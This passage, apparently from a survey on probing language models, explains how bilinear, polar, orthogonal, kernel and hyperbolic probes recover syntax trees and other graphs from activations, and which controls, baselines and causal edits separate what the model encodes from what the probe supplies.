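If W = BᵀB, then W is symmetric and vᵀWv = ‖Bv‖² is never negative. A bilinear probe can drop either restriction.

If W isn't symmetric, the score xᵀWy can express direction. Any W is the sum of S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 and T = (W − Wᵀ)/2. Swapping x and y leaves xᵀSy unchanged but reverses the sign of xᵀTy, so the scores for the two orders differ by 2xᵀTy. T has no effect on the squared distance (x − y)ᵀW(x − y), because vᵀTv = 0 for every vector v. For example, suppose that every noun has the vector (1, 0), every verb has the vector (0, 1), and the only nonzero weight is W₁₂ = 1. The score is then 1 if x is a noun and y is a verb, and 0 if they are swapped. If x is the dependent and y is the head, this W encodes the rule that nouns depend on verbs and not the reverse.

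Setting W₂₁ to 1 as well makes W symmetric again. A noun and a verb now score 1 in either order, while two nouns or two verbs score 0. This is useful for grammar, which often links words of different kinds. No matrix of the form BᵀB can produce these scores, because if x scores 0 with itself, Bx must be the zero vector, and then x scores 0 with everything. The formula above now gives a squared distance of 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 between a noun and a verb, but a real squared distance can't be negative. W is now indefinite, meaning that vᵀWv is positive for some vectors v and negative for others. Its scores can still rank candidates, so NDCG still works, but they no longer describe a layout of points in space.

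A transformer's attention heads also compare vectors with a bilinear score. A head with key matrix K and query matrix Q computes (Kx)·(Qy) = xᵀ(KᵀQ)y, which need not be symmetric in x and y. A bilinear probe therefore tests for relations in a form that the network could use.

The drawback is that the probe is larger, so it can learn more grammar from its training sentences. For BERT-large, a full W is 16 times as large as a 64-row B. Adding labels in the same way requires a separate W for each of the 37 relations in Universal Dependencies.

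### The polar probe

The polar probe uses a single matrix B to recover both the direction and the label of each link between words. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) kept distance as the sign that two words are linked, and used the angle of the line between them to show how they are linked. Chi and colleagues had already found that the differences between the vectors of linked words form clusters that match grammatical relations, although their probe received no labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained B to produce such clusters.

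Let s be the head's activation minus the dependent's, for one edge of a tree. For every two edges s and s′ in a large sample, the angular loss averages

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the edges have the same relation and 0 if they don't. Edges of the same type should therefore be parallel, and edges of different types perpendicular. Two subject edges with a cosine of 0.8 add 0.04 to the sum, and a subject edge and an object edge with a cosine of 0.3 add 0.09. The full objective is L_S + λL_A, where L_S is the distance probe's error over all pairs of words, L_A is the angular loss, and λ is 10.

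After training, the researchers average Bs over many edges of each type to get a prototype for that type. A new edge gets the label of the prototype whose cosine with it is largest in absolute value, and the sign of that cosine shows which word is the head. Suppose the subject prototype is (1, 0), the object prototype is (0, 1), and B maps "chases" minus "cat" to (0.9, 0.1). The cosines are 0.99 and 0.11, so the relation is subject, and "chases" is the head because the sign is positive. Subtracting in the other order changes the subject cosine to −0.99, which gives the same label and head.

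The two parts of the objective conflict, because giving all edges of one type the same direction distorts some distances. The distortion seems to do little harm, however, since the polar probe's UUAS was about the same as the distance probe's.

The polar probe did much better on labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained it on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank and measured how well cosines separated pairs of edges with the same relation from pairs with different ones. The AUC was 95 per cent for the polar probe, 80 for raw activations and 74 for the distance probe. They suggest that raw activations do fairly well because words of the same part of speech cluster together. They also computed the labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of edges for which the probe finds the right words, direction and label. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's LAS was about 90 per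 cent higher than the distance probe's. At layer 16, the polar probe's LAS was 62.9 for Llama-2-7B, 60.6 for Mistral-7B and 70.2 for BERT-large.

The 90 per cent gain is weak evidence about the models, because only the polar probe saw labels in training. A better test is the polar probe's AUC on a language model with random weights, which was 50 per cent, or chance. So B can't produce the clusters from arbitrary vectors. But a randomly initialised model lacks trained word vectors as well as trained layers, and some labels can be guessed from the word alone, since "the" is a determiner in almost any sentence. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the labelling depends on context rather than vocabulary.

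Training on labels may also make the distances more robust. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues separated subjects from their verbs with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". As they added adverbs, the polar probe's accuracy on the subject–verb link fell more slowly than the distance probe's.

### Polar coordinates for other graphs

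The same geometry can represent graphs that a text describes. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* uses short descriptions of object layouts, ordered variables, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. Related entities tend to be close together in such texts, so the researchers added a closing question that listed all the entities in a fixed order, and probed the activations there. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation with the true graph peaked at about 0.8 for distances and between 0.5 and 0.7 for relation types, on graphs that weren't in the training data. With random weights, both were near 0. Scores fell as the graphs grew. For metro maps and social interactions, adding two entities cut the score for relation types by more than half.

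Some relations can't have a fixed direction. If "mother of" and "father of" were fixed steps in space, a person's mother's father would be at the same point as their father's mother, because the order of addition doesn't matter. If "sister of" were a step v, going from one sister to a second and then to a third would be v + v. But the third is also a sister of the first, so v + v = v, and v must be zero. The researchers therefore gave the sibling relation no direction of its own. A polar probe can fit such graphs only locally, so a low score on a family tree may reflect the limits of the code rather than those of the model.

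They also tested whether the directions affect Llama's answers. They mapped a relation's prototype back into the model's own space and added it to the activation of the correct entity, which made the right answer more likely. Subtracting it made the right answer less likely. This is evidence that the model uses something along these directions, though a comparison with random vectors of the same length would make the evidence stronger.

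### Labels from single words

In a dependency tree, every word except the root has exactly one head, so the label of an edge can be assigned to the dependent instead. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) uses this to build DepProbe, which consists of two matrices, B and L. B is the matrix of a distance probe, and L turns each word's activation into a probability for each of the 37 relations, including "root". The tree starts from the word most likely to be the root. The probe then repeatedly adds the word closest to any word already in the tree, and every edge points away from the root.

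If the probe's edges for the chef sentence were right but its root was "chef" instead of "was", only the edge between those two words would point the wrong way. In general, a wrong root reverses only the edges on the path between it and the true root.

On multilingual BERT, DepProbe's average LAS was 60 across 13 languages, against 88 for a full parser. Ignoring labels, DepProbe found the right head for 67 per cent of words and the parser for 91 per cent. Training the parser adjusted 183 million parameters, including all of BERT's weights, while training DepProbe adjusted only 127,000. The gap in accuracy therefore reflects both information a linear map can't read and information BERT didn't encode until it was retrained. But DepProbe's scores closely tracked the parser's when both were trained on one language and tested on another. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues estimate that DepProbe's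 scores would identify the better of two training languages for the parser 94 per cent of the time.

The labelling half of DepProbe is an ordinary probe for a property of one item. It does well on determiners and other function words, which come from small, fixed sets, and less well on relations that many different words can fill. For example, it labels the copula correctly 85 per cent of the time in English, where the copula is nearly always "be", but 65 per cent of the time in Japanese. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) trained DepProbe on three controls that can separate vocabulary from context: multilingual BERT's context-free embedding layer, a fully random network, and a random network that kept BERT's trained token vectors.

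### Rotating, bending and curving the space

Three other probes keep the goal of matching path distance but change how they measure it. The mildest change is an orthogonality constraint. Any B is a product UDVᵀ, in which V and U rotate the space (or reflect it) and D stretches or shrinks each dimension. The last rotation can't change a length, so U drops out:

‖B(x − y)‖² = ‖DVᵀ(x − y)‖²

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained V and D directly. Their probe can represent the same distances as the original probe, and its UUAS on BERT-large was almost identical (82.5 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the original).

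The constraint makes it easier to see where the tree is encoded. Most entries of D shrank to almost zero, leaving 189 of 1,024 dimensions for syntactic distance. With a penalty for each dimension used, 76 dimensions worked nearly as well. Training D without V, so that the probe could only rescale BERT's own dimensions, lowered the rank correlation from 0.84 to 0.51, so the tree isn't simply stored in a few of the model's neurons. When several tasks shared one V, path distance in the syntax tree and path distance in WordNet used entirely separate dimensions at layer 16.

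The constrained probe was also slightly worse at memorizing random trees, with a correlation of 0.22 on its own training sentences compared with 0.24. Both probes can represent the same distances, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the dot product with a kernel, a function that acts as a dot product in some other, often much larger space. Their best results came from the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

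d(x, y)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(x − y)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant. The probe has no more parameters than before. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, UUAS rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. They infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. For any given B, d increases whenever ‖B(x − y)‖ does, so both put the pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. An ordinary distance probe with the same B would therefore produce the same trees and get the same UUAS. So a better linear map was already available, and the usual training hadn't found it.

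This is probably because d can't exceed √2, an explanation White and colleagues give for a different pattern in their results. The probe can't match path distances of 2 or more, so training mostly just pushes such pairs apart. The probe can then concentrate on separating neighbours from everything else, which is what UUAS rewards. The rank correlation over all distances, by contrast, rose in three languages and fell in the other three. The two other kernels they tried, polynomial and sigmoid, lowered UUAS in most languages.

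*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes a bigger change. It maps each word to a point in hyperbolic space, represented as a ball of radius 1 in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. If two points lie at radius 0.99, at right angles as seen from the centre, the shortest path between them has length 9.9 and the path through the centre has length 10.6, only 7 per cent more. In flat space, the path through the centre would be 41 per cent longer than the shortest path. Hyperbolic space therefore resembles a tree, where the only route between two branches runs through the point where they meet.

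With 64 dimensions, the hyperbolic probe reached a UUAS of 83.7 in layer 7 of BERT-base, against 79.8 for the flat probe, and 85.9 against 81.7 in layer 16 of BERT-large. Its advantage was larger for long sentences. It did no better than the flat probe on ELMo's word vectors without context (25.8 against 26.8) or on vectors that contain only word position. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT's syntax may be closer to hyperbolic than to flat, but say they can't establish this.

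Squared distance in flat space can already represent any tree exactly, given one dimension per edge, which weakens the motivation for hyperbolic probes. Hyperbolic space can still help when the fit is only approximate or has few dimensions, and the gains were largest at low ranks. Unlike the RBF kernel, it can also change the order of the distances, because a step of the same size covers more distance near the edge of the ball than near the centre. The hyperbolic probe can therefore produce trees that a distance probe with the same matrix can't.

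### Syntax trees of program code

Program code can also be parsed into trees, and the language's grammar settles what the correct tree is. In an abstract syntax tree, only the leaves are tokens. The inner nodes stand for constructions such as a loop or an assignment and have no activations, so a probe can't measure distances to them directly.

Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, solved this by converting each tree into one in which every inner node has two branches, then representing it as three lists. The first list gives, for each pair of adjacent tokens, the height of the lowest node above both. The second gives that node's label, and the third gives any extra label on a single token. Consider a block with two statements, "x = 1" and "break". Its four tokens have the heights 2, 1 and 3 between them. The largest height marks the first split, which separates "break"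 from the assignment, and the next largest separates "x" from "= 1". Only the order of the heights matters, so the probe doesn't have to predict their exact values.

The probe projects the activations onto a learned subspace and predicts all three lists from the geometry there. It recovered trees, including the inner nodes, from five models tested on Python, JavaScript and Go. The middle layers held the most information, as in language models, and the subspace had far fewer dimensions than the full space. One of the models, RoBERTa, was trained mainly on ordinary English. The probe's success on such a model may partly come from the tokens alone, since keywords and punctuation reveal much of a program's structure.

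### Does a higher score reflect the model or the probe?

When a richer probe scores higher, either the simpler probe was missing structure in the vectors or the richer one is supplying some itself. Chen and colleagues showed how far the second can go by putting a small recurrent network, called a GRU, in front of their probes. The GRU can combine information from different words, which a linear map of each word can't do. The table gives the UUAS for probes that they trained on distance and depth together:

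| Vectors | Flat | Hyperbolic | Flat with GRU | Hyperbolic with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo word vectors without context | 20.1 | 19.3 | 68.4 | 74.1 |
| Word position only | 43.4 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 86.8 |

With a GRU, the flat probe recovered 68 per cent of the edges in the sentence's tree from ELMo's vectors without context. Those vectors contain no information about that tree, so the GRU had learned to parse.

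Curving the space has no such effect on those vectors, which is some evidence that the hyperbolic gain comes from BERT. But this test is easy to pass, because a probe that treats each word separately can do little with vectors that lack context, whatever its geometry. Hewitt and Manning's random recurrent layer would be a harder test, because it mixes in context without having learned any grammar, and their distance probe already scored 59.8 per cent on it. If the hyperbolic probe raised that score by four points too, the gain on BERT would more likely come from the probe than from BERT.

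Extra capacity can also change how models rank, because it doesn't necessarily raise every score equally. BERT-base scores 4 points higher than ELMo with the flat probe but 8.5 points lower with the GRU.

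## Testing whether the model, not the probe, supplies the structure

A learned probe can fit a small graph perfectly even if the vectors have nothing to do with it. Suppose a model gives each of a graph's sixteen nodes a vector with 4,096 entries, and let these vectors be the columns of a matrix H. Sixteen vectors in so many dimensions are almost always linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and HᵀH then has an inverse. Now choose any sixteen target points, make them the columns of a matrix P, and set

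B = P(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

Multiplying by H gives BH = P(HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀH = P, so this linear map sends every node's vector exactly to its target.

Suitable targets exist for every graph. Let A be a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix I + A/16 has only positive eigenvalues, so it is the table of dot products for some set of sixteen points. Each point is at distance 1 from the origin, and the squared distance between two points is 2 − 2/16 = 1.875 for neighbours and 2 for any other pair. Each node's neighbours therefore rank first, and the NDCG is 1. If the graph is a tree, the perpendicular layout described earlier also gives exact path distances. A bilinear probe can match any table of scores, including one with directed edges.

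The probe would fit the training nodes just as well if random vectors replaced the language model's activations, so a perfect score on those nodes is no evidence about the model.

### What to hold out

The test has to use nodes or sentences that were not used to fit B. For a new vector h, the map above gives P(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀh, a mixture of the target points whose weights depend on how h resembles the training vectors. If the model arranges nodes by their place in the graph, the map places h near its true neighbours. If the vectors are random, h is nearly perpendicular to all the training vectors, so the map places it near the origin, about equally far from every target.

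Holding out edges while keeping all the nodes in training leaks information about the hidden edges. Take a graph with two groups of eight nodes, where every node is joined to the others in its group, giving 56 edges. Suppose a researcher hides 11 edges, gives every node a random vector, and trains a probe on the other 45. The probe uses the vectors to identify the nodes and pulls the members of each group together because they still share visible neighbours. It then appears to predict the hidden edges because they join nodes it has already placed close together.

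To prevent this, the researcher must remove every pair that includes a held-out node from the training set. With sixteen nodes and four held out, only six pairs contain two held-out nodes, so it is better to repeat the split many times or use many graphs with randomly assigned names.

Studies of syntax usually train and test a probe on different sentences, but the same words occur in both sets, so the probe can still learn facts about individual words. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) avoids this overlap by training a probe to predict token position on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and testing it on sequences of the digits 0 to 4. For language, sentences made of nonsense words serve a similar purpose.

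### Shuffled graphs

A probe can also do well on held-out data for reasons other than the relation under test. To measure this, a researcher can randomly reassign the vectors to the graph's nodes, then train and score a new probe in the same way. The graph keeps its shape, so the new probe's held-out score measures what the shape and the scoring rule produce by themselves. Its training score measures how much the probe can memorize, as in Limisiewicz and Mareček's test with random trees.

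A complete shuffle can be too weak a control. Linking each word to the next recovers far more edges than a random tree does, so a probe that detected only word position would appear to succeed. A stricter control would give each sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length, which keeps the tendency of nearby words to attach to each other.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this stricter kind of shuffle. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUC in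 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that a model could not have learned. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "chef" was assigned the second rule, its correct answer in every sentence was the first word. A probe can learn this only by identifying the word and memorizing its rule. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real edges minus its accuracy on these random ones.

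The table gives the percentage of words for which probes on ELMo's first layer found the right attachment:

| Probe | Real edges | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The probe with one hidden layer beats the plain bilinear probe by 3.3 points on real edges, but it learns random rules slightly better than grammar, so its extra accuracy may come from memorizing. Even the bilinear probe memorizes a great deal. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, made the bilinear probe much more selective but helped the larger probes only slightly.

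Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. For parts of speech, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess parts of speech without using context.

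Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table can solve the control task, so selectivity mainly rewards probes that are bad at memorizing. They argue that knowing a language involves plenty of memorizing and that a probe shouldn't be penalized for it. The control score also depends on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

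Rules such as "attach to yourself" are hard to use as controls for distance probes because they don't produce trees and so don't define path distances. A shuffled tree is the more natural control.

### The cost of learning the labels

A researcher who limits a probe's size or training data has to choose the limit. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced this choice with a measure that combines accuracy with the effort needed to reach it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

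A label to which a probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 0.014 bits if p is 0.99. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so its cost has to count as well. In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ items in the first block, the total is

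t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)

where the sum covers all the later labels yᵢ, and pᵢ comes from the latest probe. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probes become accurate after a few blocks and the total stays low. A "variational" version instead charges directly for the probe's weights.

Description length separated real part-of-speech tags from random ones where accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-free layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7), but the random tags took 267 kilobits to encode and the real tags 163. The gap was wider on the next layer, which includes context, with 470 kilobits for the random tags and 85 for the real ones. The variational version of the measure also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On the context-free layer, it left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags, compared with 214 and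 137 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy on this layer favoured the random tags in eight of ten settings, while description length favoured them in none.

A short code shows that the labels follow a regular pattern in the vectors, but the pattern may still come from vocabulary or word order, so code length needs the same baselines as accuracy. A distance probe gives no probabilities, so computing a code length for it takes an extra step. Agarwal and colleagues trained a related probe that turns the distances from a word into a probability for each possible head, and those probabilities could be used to compute a code length.

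### Does the sentence already contain everything?

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to probing. They define a probe's aim as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which the vectors reduce uncertainty about the labels. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence also gets unique vectors, as is almost certain with real-valued entries, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they can't contain less either. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English, not BERT. Under their definition, a researcher should also always choose the most accurate probe, however complex.

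The researchers compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, on labelling the relation between two linked words in eleven languages. BERT's advantage was largest in English, at 12 per cent of the total uncertainty of 4.48 bits per label. FastText reduced that uncertainty to 1.00 bit and BERT reduced it to 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of what fastText left. For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain was negative in six of the languages. A negative gain is theoretically impossible, and the researchers attribute it to the difficulty of training probes on limited data.

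The objection is correct about probes of unlimited power, but few researchers use probes to find out whether information exists. An untrained network also gives each sentence unique vectors, and so contains just as much information as a trained one. Yet a linear map recovers far more of the tree from the trained network, because the information there is easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge others to define "ease of extraction" more precisely. Description length is one attempt. Another is to fix the form of the probe in advance, which is the natural choice for a geometric claim because a sentence's text doesn't automatically provide a single linear map under which distance between vectors matches path distance in the tree.

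### A parser with the same parameters

A probe's training can matter as much as its form. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the distance probe with a simple parser that learns the same kind of matrix B and differs only in its training objective. The parser's loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the shortest tree it can find, so the loss is zero once the two trees match.

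In the earlier example with "the", "chef", "ran" and "was", the predicted tree was correct although every distance was wrong. The parser would have nothing left to learn from that sentence, but the distance probe would still have a total error of 2.6 over the six pairs, and training would keep adjusting B to reduce it.

The paper trained the parser and the distance probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English, but the distance probe had a higher rank correlation in all nine. So the choice of score can change which method comes out ahead, and a study that used a different method for each language model could misrank the models for the same reason. When the paper recomputed the distances from each method's predicted trees, the average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006.

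The parser's result means that a distance probe's UUAS understates how much of the tree a linear map can recover. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* tentatively recommends UUAS over the correlation because UUAS is better understood. That is reasonable for a claim about decoding, but the correlation is still the better test of whether distance in the vectors tracks distance in the tree. The parser can succeed by placing linked words "near" and all others "far", so its trees are weak evidence of whether the distances match.

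### Untrained networks

Hewitt and Manning showed with a random recurrent layer that some structure comes from a network's design, and later studies found similarly strong baselines. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a bilinear probe found 79.9 per cent of attachments using an untrained network and 89.7 per cent using ELMo's first layer. Voita and Titov found a similar pattern when they measured description length. Sending dependency labels took 158 kilobits with ELMo's context-free vectors, 103 with an untrained layer on top of them, and 80 with the trained layer. Random mixing of context therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the saving.

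Zuo and colleagues show how an untrained transformer can produce a graph. They studied small causal transformers without position vectors, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Their adjacency score is the share of comparisons in which the nearer of two earlier tokens has the higher cosine similarity to a given token. Unrelated vectors would score about 0.5. In one 22-token example, the token embeddings scored 0.39 in the untrained network and 0.54 in the trained one. After the first attention layer and every later one, both networks scored at least 0.84.

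Averaging explains this. At random initialization the attention weights are nearly equal, so the output at position k is roughly the mean of the first k vectors. If those vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the means at positions k and m, with k before m, have a dot product proportional to 1/m and lengths proportional to 1/√k and 1/√m. Their cosine is therefore

(1/m) / (1/√(km)) = √(k/m)

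Position 16 has a cosine of 0.97 with position 15 but only 0.5 with position 4. If the ground-truth graph were a chain joining each token to the next, raw cosine would rank the true neighbours first for every token except the second, for which a true and a false neighbour tie. The NDCG would be almost perfect without any training.

The real networks also pass on part of each token's own vector, so the formula is only approximate, but the pattern still appears. The untrained networks scored at least 0.97 in every layer after the embeddings, averaged over 256 samples for each of four tasks, such as addition and reversing a number. The trained networks scored between 0.76 and 0.99, so training had weakened the pattern. It was also absent from some untrained networks whose starting weights had an unusually large mean or spread.

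Comparing the trained model with an untrained one matters for any graph whose neighbours tend to appear next to each other in the input. A probe should score higher on the trained model than on an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network should keep the trained token vectors, so that the comparison isolates what the later layers learned. A baseline that uses only position is also worth adding, because it shows how much of the untrained network's score comes from adjacency.

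### Predicting the vectors from the grammar

A relation can be easy to decode and still account for very little of what the vectors contain. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Decodability* by reversing the direction of prediction. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that predicts the activation from features such as a word's identity and grammatical role. They removed one group of features, refit the regression, and measured how much the unexplained variance in the activations increased. Because the other features stay in, the increase reflects only what the removed group adds to them.

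Decoding properties from activations and reconstructing activations from those properties can give very different results. In Wav2Vec 2.0, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to reconstructing the activations.

For BERT, removing either the lexical or the syntactic features made the reconstruction worse, and the lexical features mattered more. Shen and colleagues conclude that vocabulary can't fully explain why syntax is decodable. But their syntactic features include word position and sentence length, as well as part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree. BERT receives position as an input, so some of these features' contribution may have nothing to do with grammar. The features also describe single words rather than relations between words. An encoding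 probe for relations would have to predict similarities between pairs of activations from path distances, with word order and vocabulary as competing predictors.

### Editing the structure and watching the output

Everything so far describes the vectors, and a model may not use what they contain. A correlation between probe scores and behaviour would not show that it does, because models with better vectors may do better on both. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to recover how similar two words' meanings are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. Its scores were highly correlated with accuracy on irregular word forms, a grammatical task, so one strong correlation is not enough to show that a model uses syntax. They also checked, for individual sentences, whether the syntactic probe found the critical edge, such as the one from subject to verb, and whether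 the model chose the grammatical sentence. On some of the hardest tests, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

An intervention gives more direct evidence. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used sentences with two valid parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They ran BERT up to some layer, then kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the parses. They then passed the edited activations through the remaining layers and recorded the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

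For a linear distance probe, the gradient for a pair of words is a multiple of BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ), so plain gradient descent changes the activations only along directions that the probe uses. This study used Adam, which rescales each entry of the update separately, so the edits could depart somewhat from those directions.

Edits through distance probes changed BERT's predictions as grammar requires. With a three-layer probe, edits towards the plural parse at BERT layers 6 to 14, among others, significantly raised the probability of plural verbs. A second set of sentences, including "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", gave similar results. Edits through the linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and those through the depth probe had no consistent effect.

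A version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions responded differently to the edits. Its answer to "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" should depend on the parse. Probes recovered trees from this model well, and the edits produced the intended trees, but its answers depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which parse they imposed. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the syntax the probes detect, but they acknowledge that the result doesn't prove it.

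Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. They trained probes to predict a parser's next action, such as linking two words. They then tested ambiguous text such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" can be either what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". They moved GPT-2's activations towards one parse before it predicted the next word.

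Eisape and colleagues found that edits through a probe with hidden layers shifted the continuations in the expected direction, though they describe the effects as small in absolute terms. The largest was at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations like "went on" became about 8 times as likely. The paper also gives this change as 3 nats, which would be about 20 times. Edits through a probe built on learned distances and depths did not have the expected effect, even though that geometry was present. In GPT2-XL, the ordinary distance probe's rank correlation was 0.85, the same as for BERT-base.

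Together, the two studies suggest that these models use some information about parses. The evidence that they use tree distance itself is weaker, because non-linear probes produced the strongest effects in both studies and the geometric probe failed in GPT-2.

### When an edit proves too little

Gradient edits resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, carefully chosen changes that make a network fail. Tucker and colleagues reply that their edits move the activations between two valid parses of a sentence instead of towards a wrong answer. That makes the output easier to interpret, but the edited vectors could still be unlike any the model normally produces.

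*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention commonly shift a model's representations away from those it normally produces. This shift may be harmless if later layers ignore the directions involved. It may also activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, so that the edit has the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Researchers can't easily tell these cases apart, because nobody knows the true mechanism in a real network (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026).

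Taking the new values from a real activation reduces the risk. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does this with pairs of sentences that differ minimally. If b and s are the activations at the same place in the two sentences, and a is a direction of length 1, the edited activation is

b + ((s − b)·a)a

The resulting vector has the value of s along a and is otherwise identical to b. A researcher could do the same with all the directions in a distance probe's subspace. The combination may still be one that never occurs naturally, if the value along a normally varies with something else in the vector. The method in that study learns a by maximizing the effect on the output, so a large effect on the training sentences is unsurprising. A probe's directions come from the trees alone, so a successful edit along them is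 more informative.

Researchers can also measure how far an edit moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in Gemma 3 kept a cosine above 0.99 with the originals. A cosine of 0.99 could still be well outside the normal range, because activations from different inputs usually had cosines of at least 0.997 with one another. In the paper's other control, which is more convincing, the same kinds of edit at the next token moved the activations about as far but didn't have the same effect on the model's stated confidence.

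In general, the most useful comparison is an edit of equal size made elsewhere, either along random directions, as in one of Dawes and colleagues' tests, or to other components. Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, forced attention heads that normally link verbs to their subjects to attend to a different noun. On one measure, this changed the model's predictions significantly more than the same edit to random heads did, but on the other measure it didn't. Without the comparison to random heads, both results could have been taken as evidence that the model uses the verb-subject links. Deleting a component requires the same comparison, whether the component is a head that traces edges through a graph or a signal that marks which patches belong to the same object.

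A good edit should also leave unrelated predictions unchanged. Eisape and colleagues included continuations that fit both parses or neither, which an edit to the parse shouldn't favour. The effects on these continuations were harder to interpret.

The table lists the controls that each kind of claim needs:

| Claim | Controls | Explanations they address |
|---|---|---|
| The relation is decodable | Held-out nodes or sentences; shuffled graphs that preserve position; selectivity or description length; an untrained network with trained token vectors | The probe memorized the answers, or vocabulary, word order or the network's design produced the score |
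| The relation has a geometric layout | The controls for decoding, with the form of the probe fixed in advance; rank correlation over all distances as well as UUAS | The probe found the edges without the distances matching the graph |
| The model uses the relation | Edits along the probe's directions with a predicted change in output; equal-sized edits elsewhere; unrelated outputs; a comparison with the normal range of activations | Later layers ignore the information, or any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |

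## Where syntax probes fail in language models

A probe that recovers 80 per cent of edges may still miss most edges of certain kinds. In the Penn Treebank, about 49 per cent of edges join adjacent words. If a probe found 95 per cent of those edges and 65 per cent of the others, its UUAS would be about 80. A probe that found 80 per cent of both kinds would get the same score.

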